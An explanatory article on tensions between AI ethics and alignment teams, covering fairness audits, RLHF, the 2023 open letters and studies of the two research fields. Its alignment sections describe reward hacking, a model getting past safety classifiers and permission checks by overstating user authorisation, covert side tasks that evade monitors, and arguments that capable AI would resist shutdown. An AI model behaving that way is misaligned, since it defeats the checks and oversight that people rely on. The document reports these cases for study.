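# The rivalry between responsible-AI ethics teams and long-term alignment teams inside AI companies

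## What are responsible-AI teams and alignment teams, and what does each do?

Large AI companies have employed two kinds of specialists to limit the damage their systems can do. A responsible-AI team, or ethics team, works to reduce unfairness, discrimination, privacy violations and other harms from systems in use or close to release. It deals mostly with present harms, meaning damage that AI already does to identifiable people, such as a biased decision or dangerous medical advice. An alignment team works on making highly capable AI systems pursue what their developers intend, chiefly so that people do not lose control of them. Its staff worry most about catastrophic risk, meaning mass death, loss of human control, or damage on a similar scale.

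Researchers from the two fields have argued in public for about a decade over which of these problems deserves money and attention. It is harder to tell what happened inside companies. Two teams at the same company may compete for staff, computing power or a say over releases, and both may lose out to executives and product groups who want to ship. The public argument doesn't prove that teams within a company were rivals, and neither the argument nor a rivalry explains on its own why a company closes a team.

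### Responsible-AI work

Before a company releases a feature for sorting photographs of people, a responsible-AI researcher might run the model on labelled test pictures and count its mistakes separately for men and women, or for lighter and darker skin. She might then audit the dataset behind the model to see who is missing from it. Finally, she might submit a written finding to the launch review, the internal check a product must pass before release, and recommend shipping the feature, repairing it or restricting it.

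The best-known such audit is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Buolamwini and Gebru examined two standard collections of face pictures and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. They then built a more balanced collection and ran three commercial gender classifiers on it. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, a gap that an overall accuracy figure would have mostly hidden.

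For years few companies did this routinely. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI systems. In the earlier studies, developers often discovered bias by chance or after a public complaint, and some had instructions to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for bias. Studies from 2023 onwards more often describe fixed testing procedures, specialised jobs and standard documents that record how a model was built and where it fails. Most of this evidence comes from interviews, so it shows what staff say about their work more than what researchers observed them doing. More than 120 of the studies report that companies give responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development.

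Measuring itself involves choices, as the case of COMPAS shows. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what they did over the next two years. In the table, "higher risk" means a medium or high score.

| | No reoffence, low risk | No reoffence, higher risk | Reoffended, low risk | Reoffended, higher risk |
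|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 990 | 805 | 532 | 1,369 |
| White defendants | 1,139 | 349 | 461 | 505 |

The tool treated black defendants far worse than white defendants as measured by its false-positive rate, the share of people who did not reoffend but whom it rated higher risk. That rate is 805 ÷ (990 + 805), or 44.85%, for black defendants and 349 ÷ (1,139 + 349), or 23.45%, for white defendants.

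A different measure gives a milder verdict. Among people rated higher risk, 63% of black and 59% of white defendants did reoffend, so a rating meant roughly the same thing for both groups. Call that share the tool's precision, and call the share of reoffenders it flagged its catch rate. Simple arithmetic ties the measures together:

false-positive rate = (reoffenders ÷ non-reoffenders) × ((1 − precision) ÷ precision) × catch rate

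The false-positive rate is 1.06 × 0.588 × 0.720, or about 0.449, for black defendants and 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523, or about 0.235, for white defendants. If two groups have different recorded reoffending rates, an imperfect tool with equal precision and equal catch rates for both must produce unequal false-positive rates, so somebody has to decide which equality matters. To match the white false-positive rate, the tool could wrongly flag only about 421 black defendants instead of 805. A higher cut-off for black defendants would achieve that, but it would miss more people who go on to reoffend and would treat identical scores differently by race.

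*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) showed that the data also contained a processing error, which had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error barely changes the false-positive rates, but it does affect precision, so the 63% and 59% figures are less reliable than the headline finding.

### Alignment work

An alignment researcher's week includes more training runs. Many of them involve reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people, or a model imitating their judgements, rate highly. In outline, a chatbot writes two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. Researchers use many such choices to train a separate "reward model" that predicts which answer people would prefer, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well with the reward model. Anthropic, the developer of the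 Claude models, uses crowd workers for this kind of preference selection, as well as for safety evaluation and adversarial testing, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

Much of the research starts from the fact that the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrated the difficulty with an imaginary office-cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess. Suppose the office has ten messes, each takes a minute to clean, and the robot earns one point for every minute in which its camera shows none. Over an hour, a robot that cleans properly earns 50 points, because it scores nothing during the ten minutes of cleaning. A robot that covers its camera at the start earns 60 and leaves the office dirty. Training for higher scores therefore pushes the robot towards covering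 its camera, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

The obvious fixes can also be exploited. If the designer awards a point for each mess cleaned, the robot can score higher by making messes. If the designer caps the total reward, the robot can still reach the cap by covering its camera. Amodei and colleagues also proposed "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that a well-behaved system would leave alone and that engineers monitor for tampering, though they warned that a capable enough system might recognise the trap. The problem is harder to see in chatbots, where an answer that looks right to a hurried judge can score higher than a correct one.

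Human judges can't check everything, and some tasks take too long to check. Work on this problem is called scalable oversight. Amodei and colleagues described one approach in 2016, which is similar to RLHF. Researchers collect a small number of careful human judgements and train a model to estimate the rest.

Alignment teams spend the other large part of their week looking for deception and testing whether monitoring would catch it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its monitoring of internal use had found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and the workarounds served the user's task, with no sign of a separate goal. In other tests, the model was among the best the company had examined at completing covert side tasks without detection,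 which Anthropic read as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. Those tests measured ability, and the monitoring of internal use found no long-running strategic deception.

### Where the two fields came from

Fairness researchers held their first full conference at New York University's law school in February 2018. It was organised by the community around the workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning, which had run for more than four years, together with other communities. Organisers expected over 450 people, including computer scientists, lawyers, social scientists and policymakers. Google and Facebook Research were among the funders. *Gender Shades* appeared in that year's proceedings, and one of its two authors, Timnit Gebru, later co-led Google's ethical-AI team. The conference took its present name, ACM FAccT, after the 2020 meeting.

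*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces alignment research to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Both wrote about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, as a possible threat to human survival. Effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with given resources, took up the cause and became an early funder and recruiter for it. The paper, which also finds that the two fields seldom publish together, traces AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. People with these different backgrounds could disagree about why the same system went wrong. An alignment researcher might blame a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher might blame an old inequality that the system had learned and spread.

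*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* brought the worry about control into mainstream machine learning. Three of its six authors worked at Google Brain, then Google's deep-learning research group, and one at OpenAI; the others were at Stanford and Berkeley. Announcing the paper on Google's research blog, Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative". The paper set out five problems that researchers could begin to study by experiment:

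- side effects, where a system damages something its objective leaves out;
- reward hacking;
- scalable oversight;
- safe exploration, or learning by trial without a disastrous trial;
- distributional shift, where a system meets conditions unlike those of its training.

Amodei and colleagues listed fairness, privacy and transparency as related problems and wrote that research on them had "both urgency and great promise", but they placed discrimination outside their own subject, which was accidents. The tone was sharper at four White House symposia on AI that summer. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, an interview for the Future of Life Institute, recalled watching researchers there repeatedly insist that talks should cover only short-term issues.

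### Neighbouring teams and misleading names

Companies have put both kinds of team in research divisions, product groups, and legal or policy departments. A team's place in the company shapes what it is authorised to investigate or decide, including whether it can delay a release. A research group can publish an alarming result and still have no vote on the launch. A specialist in a product group knows about the launch in advance but reports to the people who want it. Deng and colleagues found responsible-AI jobs ranging from software engineering to policy analysis, and in recent studies they also found steering committees and oversight boards that span departments.

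Some companies have distributed their central teams, moving the members into product or research groups. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) noted that Google and Meta had also distributed safety or responsibility staff. The companies said the work belonged throughout the firm. Critics replied that a dedicated team is better placed to secure resources and take part in decisions.

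Trust-and-safety staff, who are easy to confuse with responsible-AI and alignment teams, enforce the rules on how customers may use a product. They handle reports of abuse, remove content and close accounts. Responsible-AI researchers often depend on them. Deng and colleagues describe practitioners using user complaints gathered by trust-and-safety and customer-service staff in formal audits.

Other teams run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help with weapons, serious cyberattacks or escaping oversight. In September 2026, OpenAI judged that its GPT-6 Astra model met the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Alignment researchers instead study whether a model would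 use such abilities against its developers' wishes. OpenAI added a separate alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use.

A team's name is a poor guide to its work. OpenAI had a seven-person "mission alignment" team that, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, was meant to promote the company's stated mission of making advanced AI benefit all of humanity. That purpose alone does not make it an alignment team in the technical sense. "Responsibility" is also used broadly. Olah presented *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a founding text of alignment research, as part of being "a responsible steward" of technology. "Safety" may be the loosest term. Deng and colleagues used it as a search term for responsible-AI studies, while *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points to researchers who extend it to monitoring and effects on whole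 systems. Anthropic covers social bias, suicide and self-harm, weapons and deception in a single document.

A practical way to classify a team is by the work it did. Measuring whether a chatbot gives worse answers to one group of users is responsible-AI work, and training a model not to mislead its overseers is alignment work, regardless of whether "safety" or "responsibility" appears in the department's name or the manager's title. Some work is both. A medical classifier that is confidently wrong about patients unlike those in its training data harms those patients now, and it is also a case of distributional shift, one of the five problems listed in the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". A team with projects of both kinds counts as mixed, and if nobody has described a team's projects, its name isn't enough to classify it.

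## Why did the two groups distrust each other?

The two groups disliked each other even though much of their work could have belonged to either kind of team. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson took leave from the University of Texas in 2022 to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Until a few months earlier, he had assumed that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant nearly the same thing. That November, he told an audience in Austin that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, thought the remark was exaggerated but truer than one might wish.

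Much of the hostility goes back to a disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control. Alignment researchers generally expect that continued progress will eventually produce autonomous systems that nobody can control, while ethics researchers tend to put the chance near zero for the foreseeable future. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) treats this gap as a root of the quarrel because it contributes to later disputes about urgency, budgets, regulation and good faith. People who believe in the danger find skeptics reckless, and the skeptics start to wonder what others gain by promoting it.

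The two sides also weigh harm differently. Bristow and colleagues write that alignment research mostly reflects a utilitarian concern for the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics research gives priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. They stress that the two camps are stereotypes, since many people fall between them and there is much disagreement within each. The common ground they list includes support for many of the same policies and a belief that technology companies seldom take responsibility seriously.

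### The letters of 2023

The quarrel reached the newspapers in late March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk, published an open letter. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, whose text appears in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023).

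The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Gebru and Mitchell had led Google's ethical-AI team until the company dismissed them. Within days the four authors published a reply that agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to help people tell synthetic media from real, and pointed out that they had proposed the same thing in 2021. But in a passage quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those proposals and steered discussion towards imagined "powerful digital minds".

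In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, ethics researchers wrote that harms from AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Mitchell was blunter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

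The letter's timing made the distrust worse. On the day newspapers covered the letter, the Financial Times reported that several large technology companies had been shrinking their responsible-AI teams, though Google disputed the report. *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023), a story in Fortune, focused on the coincidence. An ethics researcher who read both news items could conclude that famous people were asking for caution about future AI while companies laid off the staff who checked existing systems.

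Some critics accepted more of the letter. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* agreed that misinformation, lost jobs and safety were all serious risks, but objected to how the letter described them.

In May 2023, more than 350 researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman, who ran OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind (Goudarzi, 2023). Critics who already suspected that talk of extinction suited the companies could now point to their leaders' signatures.

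### The ethics side's case

The distraction argument is that attention to catastrophic risk takes money, talent and concern away from present harms. Roytburg and Miller call the result "deferred justice", meaning that people already harmed by AI have to wait while others work on a danger that may never arrive. The argument succeeds only if both kinds of work draw on the same limited resources and the work lost matters more than the work gained.

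Ethics researchers had some reason to think they were losing to alignment advocates. They believed that these advocates were better organised, recruited more students and placed sympathetic people in influential positions, according to Bristow and colleagues. Lazar and Nelson (2023) noted in *AI safety on whose terms?* that major companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current systems, though this doesn't show that the cuts funded the research.

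Alignment researchers reply that if the risk is real, working on it is not a distraction, and that public alarm about AI might draw more attention to everyone's concerns. Researchers have tried to test the second claim.

Another charge is that a company advertises its product's power when it warns that the product could end humanity. The warning also draws attention to what a future machine might do and away from what the company is doing now, such as collecting data without consent or selling a biased classifier. It may also make the company's leaders look like the natural people for governments to consult.

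The charge that these warnings are advertising fits the May statement much better than the March letter. Signing the statement required no particular action, so signatories could carry on training models. The letter called on laboratories to stop their most valuable work and on governments to force them if they refused, so it is harder to read as advertising. Häggström, who places himself mostly on the alignment side, concedes part of the charge, writing that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all gave "at least lip service" to safety while racing ahead. Still, a warning that benefits a company can be true, just as a tobacco company would gain from an accurate report that a competitor's cigarettes were more harmful.

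The third source of suspicion was effective altruism, a movement that had funded alignment research and recruited people into it from early on. In a 2022 essay for Wired, "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'", Gebru argued that wealthy donors close to the movement had financed both the research meant to make advanced AI safe and companies racing to build it, so that money given in the name of safety hastened the danger it was supposed to prevent.

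Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later extended the criticism from the movement's money to its ideas. They used the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Longtermism, the most relevant here, stresses the moral importance of the very large number of people who may live in the future. Gebru said she was mainly interested in "the eugenics angle of the whole AGI movement", in a conversation published as Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* (AGI means AI with broadly human-level abilities.) Gebru and her "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors had made a related point in 2023, when they described the Future of Life Institute as aligned with a future of "radically enhanced posthumans" and trillions of digital people (reproduced in Axbom,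 2023).

Ethics researchers also distrusted the makeup of the alignment community, which they described as small, elite and mostly white and male. They said its members would misjudge harms they had never experienced. Gebru had seen a similar lack of diversity in the wider field. In Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), she recalled that when she moved into AI research, she would see four or five Black people at conferences of thousands.

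Defenders answered that the TESCREAL label lumps together people who disagree, and that someone can worry about losing control of AI without accepting the other views it covers. Häggström advised his own side to stop leading with longtermism. He argued that if advanced AI might kill people who are alive now, people have reason to care about it even if they don't care about the distant future. His advice avoids much of the philosophical objection but not the objection about money, which is stronger because funders can influence which questions researchers choose even when they don't influence the answers.

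At times, members of one group sympathized with the other. *How to engage with AI 4 Social Justice actors*, a post on the effective altruism movement's online forum, called Gebru and Mitchell's dismissal unfair and expressed a desire to give both as much support as possible. It also noted that Gebru had recently dismissed "longtermism and effective altruism bullshit" on Twitter.

In her 2023 essay "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical", Bender argued that the two groups had never belonged to a single field that could split. On this view, journalists who wrote of a rift had invented a shared past and created an expectation that the two sides should reconcile. The fields' separate origins partly support her. But some companies employed people from both fields, and an executive may treat two teams as one budget item even if their fields developed separately.

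### The alignment side's case

Alignment researchers mainly complained that ethicists judged AI by what it could do at the time. Kelsey Piper made this point in a 2022 Vox article, excerpted in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* (Jerz's Literacy Weblog, 2023). Piper wrote that AI systems were limited partly because they lacked a good model of the world and partly because nobody had connected them to the levers of power. Engineers were working hard to remove both limits, with teams building AI-powered drones, bombs and factories. Yet nobody fully understood the systems' goals or had a good way to audit them.

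Häggström's version of the argument has three steps. First, it is possible to build a machine far better than people at the mental skills needed to take over the world. Second, someone may build one fairly soon. Third, unless its developers take great care, the machine may have goals that conflict with human welfare. He argues that this conflict could be dangerous because a capable system with almost any goal has reasons to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, both of which make success more likely. He admits that this reasoning is not a mathematical proof.

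Alignment researchers complained that they got ridicule instead of a rebuttal. Bristow and colleagues collected words critics had used, including "fetish", "criti-hype" and, for large language models, "spicy autocorrect". The ridicule may have hurt the ethicists too. A commentator argued in The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why No One Wants AI Ethics Anymore* that mocking language models had led outsiders to ignore the ethicists' other arguments, including the good ones.

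The alignment side has turned out to be closer to right about capability. GPT-6 Astra's skill at hacking is well beyond autocorrect, which supports Piper's forecast and Häggström's first two steps more than his third. The workarounds Anthropic found in Mythos 5.1 served users' tasks, so critics can still ask for evidence that capable systems would pursue aims of their own.

The size of the stakes also divided the two groups. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive. The expected loss is 80 million lives, and a research programme that lowered the chance from 1% to 0.99% would save 800,000 in expectation. Few programmes against biased software could save as many. Such arithmetic explains why some people in alignment treat other causes as small. Aaronson's *Reform AI Alignment* describes "Orthodox" believers as those to whom climate change,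 the future of US democracy and a possible war over Taiwan all seem minor compared with AI.

But the calculation depends on its inputs, which ethics researchers attacked. The 1% is a judgement, because there are no past cases of advanced AI from which to calculate how often it causes extinction. The drop to 0.99% is a guess about what research can achieve. When a faulty system denies someone a loan or a job, the person harmed and the remedy are easier to identify. A reader who gives extra weight to people already badly off may prefer to help that person even after accepting the arithmetic.

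The scoping argument claims that ethics research yields demands too broad to build into a model or product. An engineer told to make the COMPAS risk tool "just" still has to decide which kind of equality to aim for. Roytburg and Miller mention calls for "justice" and "inclusivity" as demands that may be too vague for someone changing a model's design or training.

The argument has a weakness as an explanation for the distrust, because Roytburg and Miller draw it from writers on responsible AI, not from alignment researchers. Häggström says the alignment people he talks to almost never complain about the ethicists' work, only about being told to stop their own research. Ethics researchers have also produced specific work, such as the audit in *Gender Shades* and the watermarking proposal that the pause letter's signatories took up.

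"Align the model with human values" is no more precise a goal than "make it fair". Bristow and colleagues point out that a developer must choose between people's goals, interests and stated preferences, which can differ, and then decide how to combine the preferences of people who disagree. Engineers can use RLHF for this, but someone still has to decide whose ratings to collect.

### Hinton and Whittaker

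The quarrel became personal in May 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies much of modern AI, left Google after a decade. He told CNN that he wanted to "blow the whistle" on systems that might take control from people. When the interviewer asked about Gebru's earlier criticism of Google's language models, Hinton said that the dismissed researchers had "rather different concerns" from his, and that theirs "aren't as existentially serious" as machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over (West Hawaii Today, 2023). He added that it was easier to voice concerns after leaving a company.

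Meredith Whittaker responded to Hinton within days. She had helped organise Google employees against a military drone contract and left in 2019; she says the company forced her out, which Google denies. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, she called Hinton's interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour" by someone who had not shown up when Gebru, Mitchell and others were taking risks. She said present harms fall hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers. She was stunned that anyone would say those harms weren't existential, and took Hinton's remark to mean "Those aren't existential to me."

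Whittaker also said there was no evidence that large models are conscious, and pointed out that people can still unplug the servers. Neither point fully answers the alignment argument, because a system could pursue a harmful goal without being conscious, and unplugging the servers helps only if someone notices the problem in time and is willing to act.

Her complaint about conduct is harder to answer, because it could be true even if Hinton is right about superintelligence. She argued that people can raise concerns only if it is safe to do so, and that a senior figure who stays silent while a company punishes its critics tacitly endorses the punishment. Much the same complaint came from Mitchell. In an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2023), Mitchell said she was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his years of influence at Google, especially after Gebru's removal.

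Hinton later put his view more carefully. He still ranked a takeover by digital intelligence as the more serious threat, but said that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Häggström accused Gebru and Torres of quoting the comparison without the ending about bias and discrimination, and by then each side was looking for bad faith in what the other wrote.

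### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Häggström treats the distraction argument as a problem of two neighbouring fields sharing a pool of attention and money. If the pool is fixed, ethics loses whatever alignment gains. But if alarm about alignment makes people care more about AI's effects in general, the pool grows, and ethics may get some of the increase. Only evidence can show which effect is larger.

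Two early studies examined how attention to AI safety affects attention to and support for AI ethics. Grunewald (2023) measured attention and resources for AI ethics after the open letters and found that they rose substantially over the rest of that year. ChatGPT's popularity was also increasing interest in AI generally, so the letters may have caused little of the rise. Friedrich (2023) ran an experiment in which people who first read about AI safety concerns then showed more support for tackling problems in AI ethics.

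The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published a more direct test in 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned participants much more than extinction did.

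This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines use up the public's concern. It is weaker evidence about newspapers, which have limited space and may run one story in place of another, and about the effect of hearing the same message for years.

The survey is even weaker evidence about a company's budget. Participants can say they are "very concerned" about both bias and extinction, but if a company has 40 research posts, 25 in ethics and 15 in alignment, it can't add five alignment researchers without losing five ethicists unless the total grows. If public alarm persuades the company to pay for 50 posts, both teams can grow. The public's answers would look the same in either case. Executives also respond to regulators, competitors and their own convictions, and may decide to spend the money on a product instead.

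### How far apart are the two fields?

Public arguments attract the people who most like arguing, so it helps to look at researchers' ordinary work too. Roytburg and Miller studied who writes papers with whom. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove irrelevant results. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They counted a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if all its matching terms came from one list, and as mixed if it had terms from both. They classified each author in the same way, based on all of that author's papers.

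Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship ties were between people in the same group. But 51% of those authors were mixed, which seems hard to reconcile with the idea of two completely separate communities.

The group figures help to explain it. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' ties, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' ties, were with their own group. Suppose there were 100 ties between the groups. Those percentages would imply about 277 ties within safety and 214 within ethics, and the overall share would be

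(277 + 214) ÷ (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%

So the headline figure of 83.1% is exactly what a network with only two groups would give. The same calculation reproduces the overall figures Roytburg and Miller give after removing their best-connected authors. They apparently either left out mixed authors' ties or assigned each mixed author to one side, but they don't say which. If they left those ties out, the 83.1% covers only 2,236 of the 4,564 repeat authors and omits the people most likely to connect the fields.

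The 51% figure also calls for caution, because one incidental term can make an author count as mixed and the term lists overlap. "AI transparency" is a safety term, and "transparency" is an ethics term. A researcher who publishes twice on transparent models may therefore appear to connect the two communities without having met anyone from the other one.

There is still a real gap, since random pairing between two groups of this size would keep only about half of all ties inside a group. But some of the other evidence for separation is weaker than it first appears. Within five steps through the co-authorship network, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with an expected 21.5% if researchers had been labelled at random. Only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs could do so, so by this measure ethics researchers were slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

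Co-authorship can't distinguish dislike from lack of interest. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) came closer by examining how papers in each field discuss the other. The study gathered 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection, research laboratories and individual researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how closely it engaged with the other field and one for how far it combined the two fields' concerns. Counting a 3 or 4 as high on each scale gave four modes of engagement. The counts leave out 19 papers whose full text was not online.

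| Mode | Engagement with the other field | Combination of concerns | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Most of the papers (95.4%) don't engage with the other side. Fewer than 1% openly confront it, and 26 of those 32 papers came from the ethics side. Some of these argued that fears about losing control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack, and others argued that talk of future threats hides present harm. The imbalance is consistent with Häggström's impression that calls for the other side to step back come overwhelmingly from ethicists. People who believe they are losing money and influence have more reason to object, so the imbalance doesn't show that ethicists are more quarrelsome by nature.

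Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension, but their scoring can't detect a refusal. A paper on detecting unusual inputs to a neural network gets the lowest score if it never mentions ethics, even if its authors simply had no reason to. Most of the 95.4% may reflect ordinary specialisation. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field.

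The classification is also somewhat rough. The two researchers checked 272 papers by hand, including every paper that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes. They checked only 100 papers from the disengaged group. Their initial agreement scores were 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The scores rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own judgements, so the later figures are not an independent check. A few dozen papers could easily belong in a different row of the table, but only a very large error would make confrontation common.

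When researchers in one field engaged with the other, they usually discussed values. Reward modelling, the technique behind RLHF, came up in 37.5% of the confrontational papers and about a quarter of the bridging ones, compared with roughly 10% of the disengaged papers. Some researchers used it to ask whose moral views a system should follow. Others doubted that anyone could combine conflicting values into a single target. None of the confrontational or bridging papers dealt with robustness against attack, a core topic in technical safety research.

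Together, the two studies suggest that indifference was much more common than hostility in published research. They may miss much of the hostility, since neither covers social media or the online forums where many of the insults appeared, and conference reviewers would probably remove insults from papers. The studies also didn't observe teams inside companies, where two departments could fight over the same research positions even if their papers never mentioned each other.

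## What do the two kinds of team compete for inside a company?

A responsible-AI team and an alignment team both depend on their company for a mandate, staff, computing power, time before a launch, permission to publish, and access to executives. When one team hires an engineer, the other often can't have that person, but giving one team a clear mandate or approving its paper usually takes nothing from the other. The interview evidence is mostly about a different conflict, in which ethics staff lose to product managers who want to launch on time. None of the main interview studies asked about alignment teams, so any account of what the two kinds of team take from each other has to be inferred largely from what their work requires.

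### Mandate and access to executives

A responsible-AI team needs the authority to see a product early and require repairs, while an alignment team needs authority over the model itself, including whether employees may use it before customers do. The two mandates can coexist. Google DeepMind describes its frontier safety framework, a set of rules for severe risks from its most capable models, as "intended to complement" Google's other responsibility practices, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of 12 developers' rules.

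The two teams' mandates conflict when a company wants a single safety sign-off, or when a problem belongs to both teams. For example, a chatbot that flatters a depressed user into trusting bad advice is badly aligned and is already harming someone, so each team could claim the problem or leave it to the other. Product managers would prefer no review or, if one is required, a single short review with predictable rules.

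Ethics staff have often had very little authority to defend. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI, mostly at large technology companies. The other four worked in machine learning and gave an outside view. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so the interviews are better evidence of how the problem works than of how common it is.

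Most interviewees found their colleagues agreeable until they recommended something that might take extra time. Product managers controlled the schedule and much of the money. An ethics specialist who wanted a new dataset or a fairness test might have to persuade one of them to pay for it from the project's budget. Before presenting his results, one interviewee would find out who had influence on a team and make sure that person attended. Another described having to contact engineers without doing so too often. Some teams cooperated, while others acknowledged the criticism and said they wouldn't act on it.

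A director at a large company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company's algorithms for racial bias. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at big technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company.

An executive could settle these disputes but seldom had a reason to. A former engineer said that no vice-president would speak up for an ethics team "getting in the way of somebody's product launch". *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), an account of the same research by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that managers sometimes refused outright when ethics staff asked for a delay. A few companies had a stronger process. Their product teams filled in an impact assessment at the start, and if the product had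 a sensitive use, such as bail or sentencing, the ethics team took part throughout development.

Earlier interviews found responsible-AI staff in an even weaker position. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people in late 2019 at 19 organisations, most of them in the United States. They chose people whose work affected products and left out those who did only research. Fourteen of the 26 worked on responsible AI alone, and 11 did it outside their official jobs. One summed up the response to a new concern as "Whose job is this?" Several said managers listened to them because they were senior, which meant junior staff with the same concern were less likely to be heard.

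The researchers then presented their early findings at a workshop, where 13 small groups discussed what would help. Several groups wanted individual employees, as well as committees, to be able to veto an AI system, and wanted nobody to be able to overrule that veto for the sake of other goals. Such a power could help either kind of team.

Alignment teams need executives at least as much, because only senior people can halt an expensive training run or reserve computing power for research that no customer has asked for. Time that a chief executive spends on runaway AI leaves less for problems such as biased medical advice, but it might also make the executive more willing to hear about other risks. Several chief executives signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but their public support doesn't show which teams they listened to. Product managers want the same executives to approve launches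 and keep them on schedule.

### Staff and computing power

The two kinds of team compete most directly for engineers who can train and test models, and the product group wants the same people. They compete less for other hires. A responsible-AI team also needs designers, policy specialists and social scientists who can find out how people use a product and whom it hurts. An alignment team may want someone who can work out what a model computes internally.

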